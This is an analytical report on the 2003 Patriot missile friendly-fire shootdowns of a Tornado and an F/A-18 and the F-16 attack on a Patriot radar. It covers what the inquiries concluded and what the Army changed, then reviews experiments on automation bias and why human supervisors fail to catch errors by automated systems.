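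Together with the two friendly jets, that makes eleven engagements, and Hawley calculates a friendly-fire rate of 18%. This is the share of Patriot's engagements that hit friendly aircraft, not the risk to each friendly aircraft, which would depend on how many flights passed safely within range. That number must have been large.

### The Tornado, 22 March 2003

The first of the two jets was the RAF Tornado ZG710, which was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait as the second aircraft in a pair. The missile hit it at 23:48 GMT on 22 March, or 02:48 on 23 March in Kuwait, so accounts give both dates. The pilot had just begun to descend and was at 17,938 feet. He and his navigator died instantly.

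The crew had no sign that their IFF was broken. Ground staff had checked the Mode 4 equipment before the engines started and found it working. A British missile unit that regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft had not reported a fault, and there was evidence that the navigator had checked his switches at the right times. Yet the Ministry of Defence inquiry found no firm evidence that the jet had replied to any IFF query during the mission. The switches showed the navigator how he had set the equipment, but not whether it was answering. There was a procedure for returning with a failed transponder, but the crew would not have known to use it.

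The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, since their main task was to protect ground troops. As the Tornado descended, its flight path met the system's broad criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and a symbol on the screen showed one coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an IFF query and received no reply. Their Mode 4 equipment was working, but they had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The inquiry thought the battery might have had trouble obtaining those codes because it had no direct voice or data link to its battalion. The crew fired one missile in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

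The inquiry concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the misclassification and the engagement. It also counted the missing Mode 1 codes as a cause, because their absence made the accident more likely. But the codes would have helped only if the fault in the aircraft had left Mode 1 working. If the transponder had lost all power, which is one way to read the inquiry's most likely explanation, it could not have replied in either mode.

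Captain Ben Martinez, a Patriot battery commander, told FlightGlobal that crews were not allowed to engage an unknown aircraft in a safe air corridor, even if its IFF was not working. Radar planes or the air operations centre were supposed to identify it. This rule should have protected a friendly aircraft with broken IFF, but it could not help the Tornado because the screen showed a missile rather than an unknown aircraft. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) repeated an early report that July that the Tornado had missed the zone cleared for friendly aircraft. That report fits poorly with the inquiry's finding that the Tornado followed the published speeds and heights. The people who wrote the return procedures had also not considered where the batteries were and which way they could fire. The inquiry thought the Tornado might have taken a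 different route if they had.

The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the inquiry. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army publication, also gives one minute for the decision, but says three minutes passed between the system classifying the Tornado as a missile and the jet being destroyed. That longer interval includes the interceptor's flight and any time before the crew began to weigh the decision, and the article cites no source for it. The inquiry had the jet's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses, so one minute is the better guide to what the crew could have done before launch.

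The crew would have done best to spend that minute waiting for the reclassification that the inquiry thought probable. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised against generic threats, with little attention to what Iraq had or to recognising false alarms. Waiting was also risky, because a real anti-radiation missile could have destroyed the radar and killed people nearby. A fuller picture of the airspace would have made waiting easier to justify. The Cove reports that the other Tornado had working IFF, so a crew who knew that the jets were flying as a pair would have had a strong hint that the silent track was friendly too.

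The British summary does not state whether the battery was in semi-automatic or automatic mode, though its description of a crew who decided to fire and then launched suggests semi-automatic. Hawley implies that at least some batteries were using automatic mode, reporting that commanders responded to the accident by looking for a way to keep that mode while preventing automatic shots. If the crew that shot down the Tornado did approve the shot, their approval added a step but no new information, and it did not catch the error.

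Central Command, the American headquarters for the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense". It attributed the misidentification to the jet's transponder and found no negligence by the crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The Ministry of Defence listed eight contributory factors, most of them on the ground. The British explanation is more useful because some transponders will always fail, and the consequences depend on how broad the missile criteria are and what else a Patriot crew can consult. The commander who reviewed the inquiry for the RAF also addressed the aircraft, recommending that every aircrew obtain an actual IFF reply after take-off and that the Tornado's cockpit warning light up for every kind of IFF failure.

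### The F-16 and the Patriot battery, 24 March 2003

In the second incident, on Monday 24 March, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery. This was the day after the Tornado loss by local time, and Central Command announced it on Tuesday, as Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* reported. The F-16 was about 30 miles south of Najaf when the battery's radar locked on to it. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar. Nobody was hurt because the radar stood some distance from the rest of the battery, according to an unnamed defence official cited in Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003).

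A pilot can tell that a radar has locked on to his aircraft, but not whether its crew intend to fire. The F-16's pilot was looking for Iraqi air defences, according to StrategyPage (2003), so he was ready to treat a radar as hostile. He also had reason to fear an American one. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the air-power historian Benjamin Lambeth on allied aircrews who found a Patriot radar locked on to them. They dropped chaff, manoeuvred hard and called the radar planes to get the battery to break off. The F-16's pilot may have mistaken the radar for an Iraqi one, or he may have known that it was a Patriot and feared being shot down anyway. Either belief would explain why he fired, but it is not clear from the public accounts which he held.

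It is also unclear whether Patriot had made a mistake. CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet* counted the incident among three occasions on which Patriot failed to tell friend from enemy. But a lock shows only that the radar was following the aircraft closely, which it might do before the aircraft has been identified. FlightGlobal reported that Central Command described the Tornado and F-16 incidents as "separate and distinct", although it was considering changes to procedures. The Pentagon treated the three incidents together when it asked the Defense Science Board to review Patriot that June. SpaceNews summarised them as two fatal accidents and one close call.

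StrategyPage adds that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher in automatic mode, and that the software apparently recognised the F-16's IFF signal. StrategyPage names no source, and no other account mentions mortar fire or an empty control station, so the story is weak evidence. If it is true, Patriot identified the aircraft correctly with nobody at the controls, while the pilot attacked his own side. That would count against the assumption that adding a person always makes a weapon safer.

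### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the Tornado loss, commanders wanted a second look at each target before Patriot fired. According to Hawley, they kept batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The computer could classify a track and prepare an engagement, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

Unlike semi-automatic mode, keeping the launchers on standby did not require anyone to approve an attack on a particular track, a difference that was easy to miss. Only the state of the launchers prevented a shot, so an order to ready them would also be an order to fire if the computer already had a target. Everyone who could give that order had to remember this when a missile seemed to be coming. Hawley later wrote in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that standby was not "a good solution" to the problem of automatic engagements.

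Lieutenant Nathan White, aged 30, was near Karbala in central Iraq, flying one of two Navy F/A-18C Hornets back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident McDonnell Douglas F/A-18C Hornet 164974, Thursday 3 April 2003*, a user-contributed entry, puts the shootdown at 00:45 local time on 3 April. It was still 2 April by Greenwich time, which would explain why sources disagree about the day.

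The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) recounts the sequence, based on Central Command's summary of its investigation. One Patriot battery misidentified White's jet as an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion's coordination centre, where staff wrongly designated its flight path as a missile track. Seconds later, another battery, closer to the front, also took the jet for a missile. Its crew decided that the missile was aimed at them and the unit they were protecting. With each report, operators at both batteries and the centre became "increasingly confident" that they were all seeing the same hostile missile.

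Agreement of this kind is convincing only if the sources' errors are independent. Suppose each of two radars shows a false missile in one case out of ten. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong together once in a hundred cases. If the same interference or software flaw causes the errors in both, they will be wrong together as often as one case in ten, and the second report adds no evidence. The batteries used the same kind of radar and software, and the coordination centre worked from the data they sent.

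Riggs had left the unit by then, so his account of that night comes from unnamed Army sources. They told him that the symbol on the screen of the second unit, Echo Battery, looked nothing like the false tracks its crew had seen before. The computer had calculated a launch point in Iraq and an impact point at Echo's own position. An earlier intelligence briefing had predicted heavy attacks with chemical warheads in that area. The track therefore fitted what the crew had been told to expect, and because the missile appeared to be about to hit them, they had only seconds to discover that the track was false.

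An officer in the coordination centre then ordered Echo to ready its launchers. The battery was in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the system fired two missiles as soon as a launcher was available, before anyone had checked the target's speed. According to Riggs's sources, pressing a single button would have shown whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or of an aircraft. A few seconds later, the screens showed the supposed missile as destroyed. The crews were euphoric until they learned that they had hit a friendly aircraft.

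The accounts disagree about what the order was. According to The Washington Post, Central Command's summary stated that the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Riggs had reported ten months earlier that the order was to bring the launchers up, which set off an automatic launch. Hawley, who had read the inquiry's documents and interviewed people who knew the case, quotes the order as "Bring your launchers to ready". He adds that the battalion's tactical director wanted only to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The director's state of mind is harder to establish than his words, but Riggs and Hawley, who had different sources, agree that he ordered the launchers made ready. A summary written later could have described that order by its effect, as an order to launch.

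Central Command also found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, as NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported, but its public summary did not identify them. Hawley maintains that the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do. Both can be right, because the order or the missing speed check may have broken a rule even though the crews trusted the track as their training encouraged. Central Command decided no disciplinary action was warranted, although an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, which Hawley disputes.

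The accounts differ more fundamentally on what the radar was tracking. According to Central Command, operators mistook White's jet for a missile. Hawley wrote in 2017 that there was no ballistic missile and that the system had reported a false track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. He infers that the PAC-3 interceptor's own seeker looked for the reported missile, found nothing and locked on to White's jet, which was nearby. He does not cite flight data for this, and in 2007 he had described the F/A-18 itself as misclassified, which is closer to Central Command's version.

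Riggs's sources partly support the view that the computer had attached the missile symbol to a real aircraft. They said the other Hornet in the pair also changed on the screen from an unknown target into a ballistic missile. That would be a strange coincidence if the tracks had nothing to do with the jets, although interference might have corrupted the tracks of real aircraft, in which case both explanations would be partly true. The answer affects how much a supervisor could have done. If the radar was following the jet, the speed data might well have exposed the error. But if the track came from interference alone, the computer could have calculated a missile's speed for an object that did not exist, and checking that speed would have made the crew even more confident. According to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders was working, so the evidence that could have settled the question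 may never have existed.

The case of the other Hornet suggests that checking did help. Alpha Battery, about 100 miles south of Echo, had orders to launch at it. But the supposed missile was not about to land on Alpha, which gave its officers more time. They examined the flight data and held their fire. The next day, Echo's screen showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once while the battery was out of contact with the coordination centre. Its crew had the authority to shoot, but their commanders no longer trusted the system and did nothing. Riggs's sources believed that the fifteen supposed missiles were friendly aircraft.

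## What investigators concluded about Patriot, and what the Army changed

By the end of the invasion, one battery's commanders trusted Patriot so little that they ignored fifteen missile symbols on their screen. Investigators spent the next two years studying what had gone wrong with the system and its crews. Military boards of inquiry reconstructed the shootdowns, the Defense Science Board reviewed Patriot's performance across the whole war, and a team from the Army Research Laboratory studied the crews. Two analysts at MIT used public material to examine the chain of command and the radar. The studies disagreed about the main weakness, and how much a more alert supervisor could have helped depends on which weakness it was.

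### Three shortfalls

A Defense Science Board task force reviewed Patriot between August 2003 and June 2004 and called its missile defence a substantial success (Defense Science Board, 2005). Data from other sensors was good enough to count eight of the nine missile engagements as successes. The task force was more critical of the friendly-fire incidents, but warned that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed.

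The task force found that Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Its members were puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Philip Coyle, a former head of the Pentagon's operational test office, told Government Executive that joint tests had exposed communications problems in telling friend from foe as far back as the early 1990s. The task force wanted the services to repair Mode 4 and add protections such as safe corridors for returning aircraft. Corridors don't depend on a transponder, but they would not protect an aircraft that appeared on the screen as a missile, as the Tornado did.

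Another shortfall was a lack of shared situational awareness. The task force concluded that the communication links and the ability to match tracks from different sensors were "simply not there", although commanders tended to assume that Patriot, Aegis and the radar planes routinely exchanged data and matched their tracks. Rules may also have been an obstacle, since one briefing to the task force covered a ban on moving data in and out of the theatre and limits in Pentagon regulations on matching tracks.

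The task force also criticised Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software as poorly suited to the war. The system worked largely automatically, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. This approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every missile that Patriot engaged. The task force called for "more operator involvement and control", with new software, displays and training to support it. Hawley quotes another unclassified recommendation, that crews should train on confusing scenarios that include events they have not been briefed on.

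A spokesman for Raytheon told SpaceNews the review had confirmed that Patriot performed as designed. That may be true, but it is a weak defence against the complaint that the design did not suit the war. Coyle thought operators could have more say in the decision to fire without delaying it much. Baker Spring of the Heritage Foundation, a think tank, worried about overreaction. He pointed out that Patriot had probably saved hundreds of lives, and hoped the Pentagon would modify the system without slowing future operations.

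### How rare errors became a large share of the shots

The task force noted that 60 Patriot fire units could have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft during 41,000 coalition flights, so even a very unlikely failure might lead to friendly fire. The calculation below uses the task force's figures but is not in its published summary.

Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 friendly sorties, or one in 20,500. Crews engaged only nine real missiles, so two of their eleven engagements were wrong, which is Hawley's 18%. Both figures count the same two errors, but the rate per sortie makes Patriot look very safe because there were far more friendly flights than engagements.

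Suppose Iraq had launched far more missiles, Patriot had engaged them all, and friendly aircraft had flown the same number of sorties at the same risk.

| Real missiles engaged | Friendly aircraft shot down | Share of engagements that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 | 2 of 11, or 18% |
| 90 | 2 | 2 of 92, or 2.2% |
| 900 | 2 | 2 of 902, or 0.2% |

The radar, the software and the crew are equally good in every row, and only the number of real missiles differs. A crew about to fire needs to know how likely it is that this particular missile is real, which can't be read from the rate per sortie. Trusting the system will rarely lead to a wrong shot if 900 missiles are coming, but it will do so nearly one time in five if nine are coming over a month of constant friendly flying.

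By the same calculation, Patriot would have needed an error rate of about one in 450,000 sorties, roughly 22 times lower than the actual rate, to keep wrong shots to 1% of engagements when there were only nine real missiles. Improving the software alone would be a hard way to achieve that. A separate source of information, such as a radar plane already following the friendly aircraft, might catch many of the remaining errors.

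These figures are rough, partly because the same risk could easily have produced no shootdowns or four instead of two. Many of the 41,000 sorties must have stayed out of Patriot's range, so the risk to an aircraft within range was higher than one in 20,500. The computer also made other mistakes that didn't lead to shootdowns, because crews held their fire against those false tracks. In a mass attack, the error rate might rise as radar signals multiplied and crews had less time to think.

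Iraq fired more than nine missiles. The Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* notes that the Army did not fully explain why Patriot failed to target several others. These missiles don't change the 18%, because no crew engaged them, but each one would have made a new missile symbol slightly more believable.

### Why the crews trusted the screen

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory how to make Patriot crews vigilant when it mattered. In an email, he described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He also wanted to understand how his branch of the Army had got into a position where the shootdowns were almost inevitable, rather than get another step-by-step account of them. Hawley and his colleagues spent that summer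 and autumn reading inquiry documents, interviewing people and watching crews train.

Hawley's team found that engineers had automated every function they could and left the operators whatever the computer couldn't handle. During design and testing, almost nobody worked out what those remaining tasks were, whether people could do them, how to train for them, or how reliable the crew and computer would be together. Hawley calls this "undisciplined automation". One result was an automatic mode that gave operators few points at which they could influence the system's decisions.

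The training made matters worse because the Army taught air battles much as it taught equipment set-up, as a series of routines to master. Crews who were good at the routines believed they were ready for combat, and so did their commanders. An Army board of inquiry criticised this emphasis on "rote drills" at the expense of judgement, and concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". This training, together with unquestioning trust in the system, led to what Hawley calls a loss of effective control, in which people sat at the consoles but the computer in practice determined what to shoot.

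Hawley had access to documents that outside critics have never seen. He had also been warning the Army about automation since 1992, which may have inclined him to find the problems he had predicted. His diagnosis is more convincing because others agreed with it. The Army's board criticised the training, and the Defense Science Board criticised the reliance on automation. *Operation Iraqi Freedom*, an Army information paper from September 2003, had already conceded that training problems might have contributed to friendly fire.

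Hawley's remedy is less certain than his diagnosis. In 2004 his team recommended more effective operator control and greater expertise, but by 2017 he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for someone supervising such a system. He wrote that people are very poor at this kind of monitoring, and that in many respects it is unreasonable to expect them to do it reliably. If he is right, better training would reduce wrong shots but could not be the only safeguard.

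### The dispute over a reprimand

The same disagreement about what a supervisor can reasonably do arose over the tactical director in the F/A-18 case. The Army board found that he had enough evidence to stop the missiles after they were launched, and recommended that a general reprimand him for failing to do so. Hawley considers this finding an obvious case of hindsight bias, the tendency to think that an outcome was easier to foresee than it was.

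The order to ready the launchers set off the shot, but according to Hawley, the board criticised the failure to abort the missiles, not that order. Sources of the television reporter Riggs described only a few seconds between the launch and the apparent kill. In that time, the director would have had to reject a track that two batteries and his own centre had accepted, then get an abort order to the battery. Alpha Battery's officers did reject the false track of the other Hornet, which gives the board's criticism some support, but they had more time and had not yet fired.

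Hawley has the stronger case on the public evidence. The board may have relied on classified evidence that would change this, such as a clear sign on the director's screen that the track was false. Central Command punished nobody, and the pilot's father, a former combat pilot, told The Washington Post that he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

### Decisions above the battery

Hawley's team reviewed years of design and training. In his MIT master's thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) instead studied the night of the Tornado loss, working up the chain of command. He used a method developed by his supervisor, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, which treats an accident as a failure of control and not just a series of broken parts. The analyst lists the conditions that keep a system safe, such as having a second way to identify an aircraft,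 and finds out who was supposed to maintain each one. The analyst then asks what those people believed and why their decisions made sense to them.

McCarthy found weaknesses at every level from the battery to the combined headquarters in Qatar. The Patriot crew believed that Mode 4 would be enough to identify any friendly aircraft. Their battalion headquarters let them operate without a data link or Mode 1 codes, so they had no second means of identification. The battalion could still have sent them narrower criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles by radio relay, which the crew could have typed into the system by hand. At the air base, ground staff tested only Mode 4 before the Tornado took off, and nobody warned its crew during the mission that their IFF was not responding. The air and land commands had exchanged liaison officers but still coordinated poorly.

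Commanders chose to let the battery operate on its own because its communications equipment was late and troops at Camp Doha needed protection from missiles. That was a reasonable response to the danger from Iraq, but it left the crew isolated. McCarthy thinks the radio relay was too slow for them to have asked the battalion about the track in time. The crew needed better information, because they already had the authority to hold fire and more control would have done little for them.

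McCarthy recommended that controllers check an aircraft's IFF whenever they hand it to another controller, and tell its crew if there is no reply. This could have exposed the Tornado's fault before the aircraft came near the battery. The warning might still not have been enough, because the British inquiry found that the instructions for flying without IFF were misleading. McCarthy also wanted the Army to set conditions that a battery must meet before it operates alone, and to match the missile criteria to the weapons an enemy actually has.

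McCarthy's proposal that crews learn to classify targets independently of the computer is harder to carry out, because an isolated crew gets its speed and height data from the same radar as the computer. He relied on the published British and American summaries, which limited what he could establish about the higher headquarters. He could not determine, for instance, whether the battalion had considered the risk to friendly aircraft when it let the battery operate alone.

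### Ghost targets

Theodore Postol, an MIT professor who had exposed Patriot's poor record against Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War, concentrated on why the screens showed missiles that weren't there. In a set of slides titled *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, he suggested that the batteries' radars were interfering with one another.

A radar measures an object's distance by timing the echo of its own pulse. Suppose two Patriot radars, A and B, are operating in the same mode and tracking the same aircraft. The aircraft reflects pulses from both. If one of B's pulses reaches A a ten-thousandth of a second after A's own echo, A may treat it as an echo from something farther away. Radio waves travel 30 km in that time. Since a radar halves the round trip to get the distance, A would show a false object, or ghost, 15 km beyond the aircraft.

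The ghost appears in the same direction as the aircraft but farther away, and because the radar points upwards, it also appears higher. It may seem to move faster, since a more distant object must cover more ground to stay in line with the aircraft. Postol's diagrams show that at certain aircraft heights and distances between radars, a ghost's height, speed and rate of descent could closely match those of a short-range ballistic missile.

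This would explain much of what crews saw. A ghost 15 km from the aircraft that caused it would look like a missile in an empty part of the sky, and Riggs had reported that there was usually nothing where the false tracks appeared. John Pike told MIT Technology Review that the Army had never planned to operate so many Patriot batteries so close together, which could be why the problem had not shown up in peacetime training. Hawley later said that investigators attributed the F/A-18 track to electromagnetic interference, which also supports Postol's explanation but does not confirm this particular mechanism.

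Postol called his explanation a guess, and he had to estimate where the batteries were. It is plausible for the F/A-18 and the other false tracks, but it isn't needed to explain the Tornado case, because the British inquiry found that the jet's real flight path met the missile criteria. If he was right about the F/A-18, a report from a second battery was even weaker confirmation than it seemed, because the second radar could have helped create the false track.

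Postol also told MIT Technology Review that two of the interceptors had changed course sharply to reach the friendly jets, when they should have been searching only a limited area. He concluded that something was wrong with their homing systems. A stricter limit on where an interceptor may search for its target could save an aircraft even after everyone on the ground has made a mistake.

### What the Army changed, and what it had not changed by 2017

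The quickest change came after the F/A-18 loss, when, Hawley writes, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers specifically approved the shot. The order may have taken time to reach everyone, since Riggs's sources said that Echo Battery still had permission to shoot the next day. The restriction protected friendly aircraft but made it much harder to stop ballistic missiles, because there is often too little time to obtain approval before one lands. Hawley thinks it effectively took Patriot out of the war, and that it was lucky Iraq had no more missiles for Patriot to stop. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

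According to The National Interest's *Fact*, commanders also barred crews from using fully automatic launcher modes and told pilots to use unencrypted IFF, which was more reliable. Iraq's air force was not flying, so there was little risk of an enemy copying the code. Using unencrypted IFF would be much riskier against an opponent whose aircraft were flying.

The Army then added a software feature called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent to each engagement, according to Hawley in Armed Forces Journal. It replaced the practice of putting launchers on standby, so an order to ready a launcher can no longer set off a shot by itself. Like semi-automatic mode, it offers no protection if the crew believe a false track. The Army also increased oversight of firing decisions within the chain of command.

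The Army also changed its training, but less. Instructors added incidents like those of 2003 and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley thinks the Army's most important reform may have been accepting that Patriot can be wrong. His team also worked with the air-defence school on a trial course in which experienced operators coached soldiers from a working Patriot unit through deliberate practice. The results were good, but the Army responded mainly by letting units buy the extra training equipment. It did little to adopt the teaching method, which Hawley thought mattered more. The Pentagon's test director, J. Michael Gilmore, later found that Patriot had become complex enough to need more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

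Hawley reported that by 2017 the Army had not substantially lengthened training. It moved soldiers to other jobs before they became truly proficient, and even a basic professional standard takes several years to reach. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred when the Army tested new Patriot software, especially when a test departed from its script and crews faced something they had not practised.

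The Defense Science Board had expected the Medium Extended Air Defense System to improve the sharing of data. It would have three radars covering the whole horizon and close links to other defences, and Patriot was due to migrate fully to it by about 2015. In 2017, Hawley still described Patriot as in use, and he saw the same problems in the development of its successors. Engineers continued to postpone most testing with real operators until the design was nearly complete, when it was too late to change much.

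The IFF shortfall has changed most since the task force reported, because Mode 5 was due to replace Mode 4 by 2020. However, a crew still needs another way to recognise a friendly aircraft whose transponder has lost power. Hawley's criticisms of training and personnel policy date from 2017, so they do not show how well the Army prepares its Patriot crews in 2026.

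## Experiments on why supervisors fail to intervene

By 2017 Hawley doubted that people could reliably monitor a system like Patriot. Psychologists have studied how well people monitor equipment since the 1940s, mostly by testing students or pilots on simulated instruments. They have found several ways a supervisor can fail, and the difference matters because a crew that misses a warning needs different help from one that believes a false warning.

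### Attention during a long watch

The Royal Air Force suspected that its radar operators became less alert during a watch, and asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In his experiment, published in 1948, people watched a pointer move in regular steps around a plain clock face and had to report when it occasionally jumped twice as far. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour of a two-hour session and then declined more slowly, although a telephone call part-way through restored it for a time. In a later test, 26 men and 26 women watched 16 targets on a simulated air traffic control screen for two hours and became steadily slower to notice changes in the letters and numbers.

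This decline fits the long boredom that Major General Vane described in Patriot crews, but it does not explain the shootdowns well. Faded attention makes people miss things, but the crews who shot down the Tornado and the F/A-18 saw the missile symbol and acted on it. The experiments are closer to what happened on USS Stark, where nobody in the combat information centre noticed the Mirage turn towards the ship. Even there, the crew's belief that they were in no danger may explain more than tiredness does.

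### Complacency and consistent machines

An operator is complacent when he assumes without good reason that a system is working properly, and so stops checking it. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, suspected that a machine's consistency was one cause of complacency. If it behaves the same way every time, people may form an opinion of it early and never revise it.

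They tested this on 24 adults in a simulated cockpit. Each person used a joystick to keep a circle on target and pumped fuel between tanks, while a computer watched four gauges. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. The computer corrected most of them, and the person had to spot the rest. For half the participants, the computer corrected the same number in every block, either 14 or nine, and for the other half it alternated between 14 and nine.

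Both groups did about equally well in the first block, but their results then diverged. After the fourth block, people with the alternating computer were catching more than 80% of the faults it missed, while those with the constant computer still caught few. In the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched off the automatic monitoring. The group with the constant computer improved, but still did worse than the other group.

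Surprisingly, when the computer's reliability stayed constant, it made no measurable difference whether the computer caught 14 faults per block or only nine. The experiment could easily have missed a modest difference, because its 24 participants were split between four patterns of reliability. Still, people whose computer missed seven faults in every block apparently did not watch the gauges much more closely than people whose computer missed fewer.

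Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that when people had nothing to do except monitor the automation, they detected faults very efficiently, however reliable it was. Mackworth's subjects also had only one task and still got worse, perhaps because a slightly longer jump is harder to see than a gauge that has moved off centre. The 1993 result suggests that complacency depends partly on how people divide their attention. That is an argument for giving one member of an air-defence crew no job except to check tracks, at least for short periods.

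### Errors of omission and commission

People who use an automated aid can make two kinds of error. In an error of omission, they don't respond to a problem because the aid did not alert them to it. In an error of commission, they follow a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it, or despite evidence against it. The psychologist Linda Skitka, working with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, measured both.

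*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students who flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They tracked a target with a joystick, pressed a button when they passed points on a map, and responded when gauges entered a red zone. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response, while the other half had only the instruments. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

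| Average result | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Correct responses to the 88 events that the aid handled properly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid also obeyed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter obeyed all six. The students obeyed this often even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82% on average when the true figure was 94%. This suggests that telling a crew their system makes mistakes may change their opinion of it more than their behaviour.

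Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the findings as a warning about modern cockpits, but the aid improved the overall score. It added about eleven correct responses where it worked and lost about two where it gave no prompt and four where it was wrong, for a net gain of five. That would be a good result if every event mattered equally. In air defence, one wrong instruction may be a missile symbol on a friendly jet, so a crew can score better on average and still do worse in the cases where a mistake kills people on its own side.

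Later experiments with similar aids suggest that people make errors of commission in different ways. Some check only some of the other instruments, or none. Others see that a reading contradicts the aid but discount it. Still others look straight at the contradictory reading without taking it in, and an operator who did this would sincerely believe that he had checked.

### Taking over when the machine fails

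The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that engineers create many of these difficulties by automating the tasks they know how to automate and leaving the operator the rest, which are often the hardest. The operator must also take over when the machine fails, but automation has removed the everyday practice that would keep the necessary skills sharp. Failures tend to come in unusual conditions, which demand more skill than normal. As a machine becomes more reliable, its operator gets less practice at handling failures. Hawley's account of how engineers designed the Patriot operator's job closely matches Bainbridge's argument.

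Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of the argument in 1995. They gave people a navigation task with advice from a computer, varied how much control each person kept, and then made the computer fail. People with poorer situational awareness took longer to decide after it failed. People who had kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought people lost awareness mainly because they had passively received information they would otherwise have worked out for themselves.

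*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) compared several ways of dividing a control task between a computer and 30 participants. While the automation worked, participants benefited most from having the computer carry out the chosen actions. When it failed, they found it harder to recover because they had been removed from that part of the task. Patriot's automatic mode also leaves carrying out the engagement to the computer, while semi-automatic mode gives the operator a small part in it.

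The evidence is mixed. In another experiment, Parasuraman's team had 24 adults work by hand for ten minutes, then with one task automated for ten minutes, then by hand again. The team found no lasting loss of performance when people took the task back. Only six people worked with each automated task, and ten minutes is very short compared with the days or weeks a battery may spend waiting. Still, the result suggests that brief, regular turns at manual control could keep a crew in practice.

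### Identifying aircraft in ten seconds

Mary Cummings wrote about automation bias in time-critical decision aids in 2004, but few later experiments used a military task. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports one with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from the enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft.

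After most answers, a supposed team-mate gave a recommendation, and participants could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the team-mate was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and whether it had been extensively tested and trained or was still being tested and trained. They also randomised whether the advice was right. In some rounds participants received no advice, and their first answer stood.

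Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge of AI to rely on it most, because they would know enough to feel confident but not enough to see its limits. The results fit this pattern, although the differences were modest. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least AI background, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most.

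Switching is only a rough measure of automation bias, because the advice was right as often as it was wrong. Participants had also averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. People who got every practice round right switched after 18% of the AI's recommendations, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. Skill at the task therefore seems to matter about as much as knowledge of AI.

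In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. These appear to be percentages of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group when they counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups.

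The gap is large, but military training may not be the cause. The adjustment accounts for the cadets' better practice scores (77% against 52%), but not for how West Point selects its students or for the three years between the surveys, during which AI tools became much more familiar.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would mean that people underused the AI far more than they overused it. That rejection rate is doubtful. The analysis was supposed to cover only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but it seems to include trials in which the first answer was right and the AI agreed, so the person had nothing to change. The 702 people did five easier rounds each and got AI advice in about 45% of them, which makes roughly 1,580 trials with any advice at all, and the published total for the public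 is 1,592.

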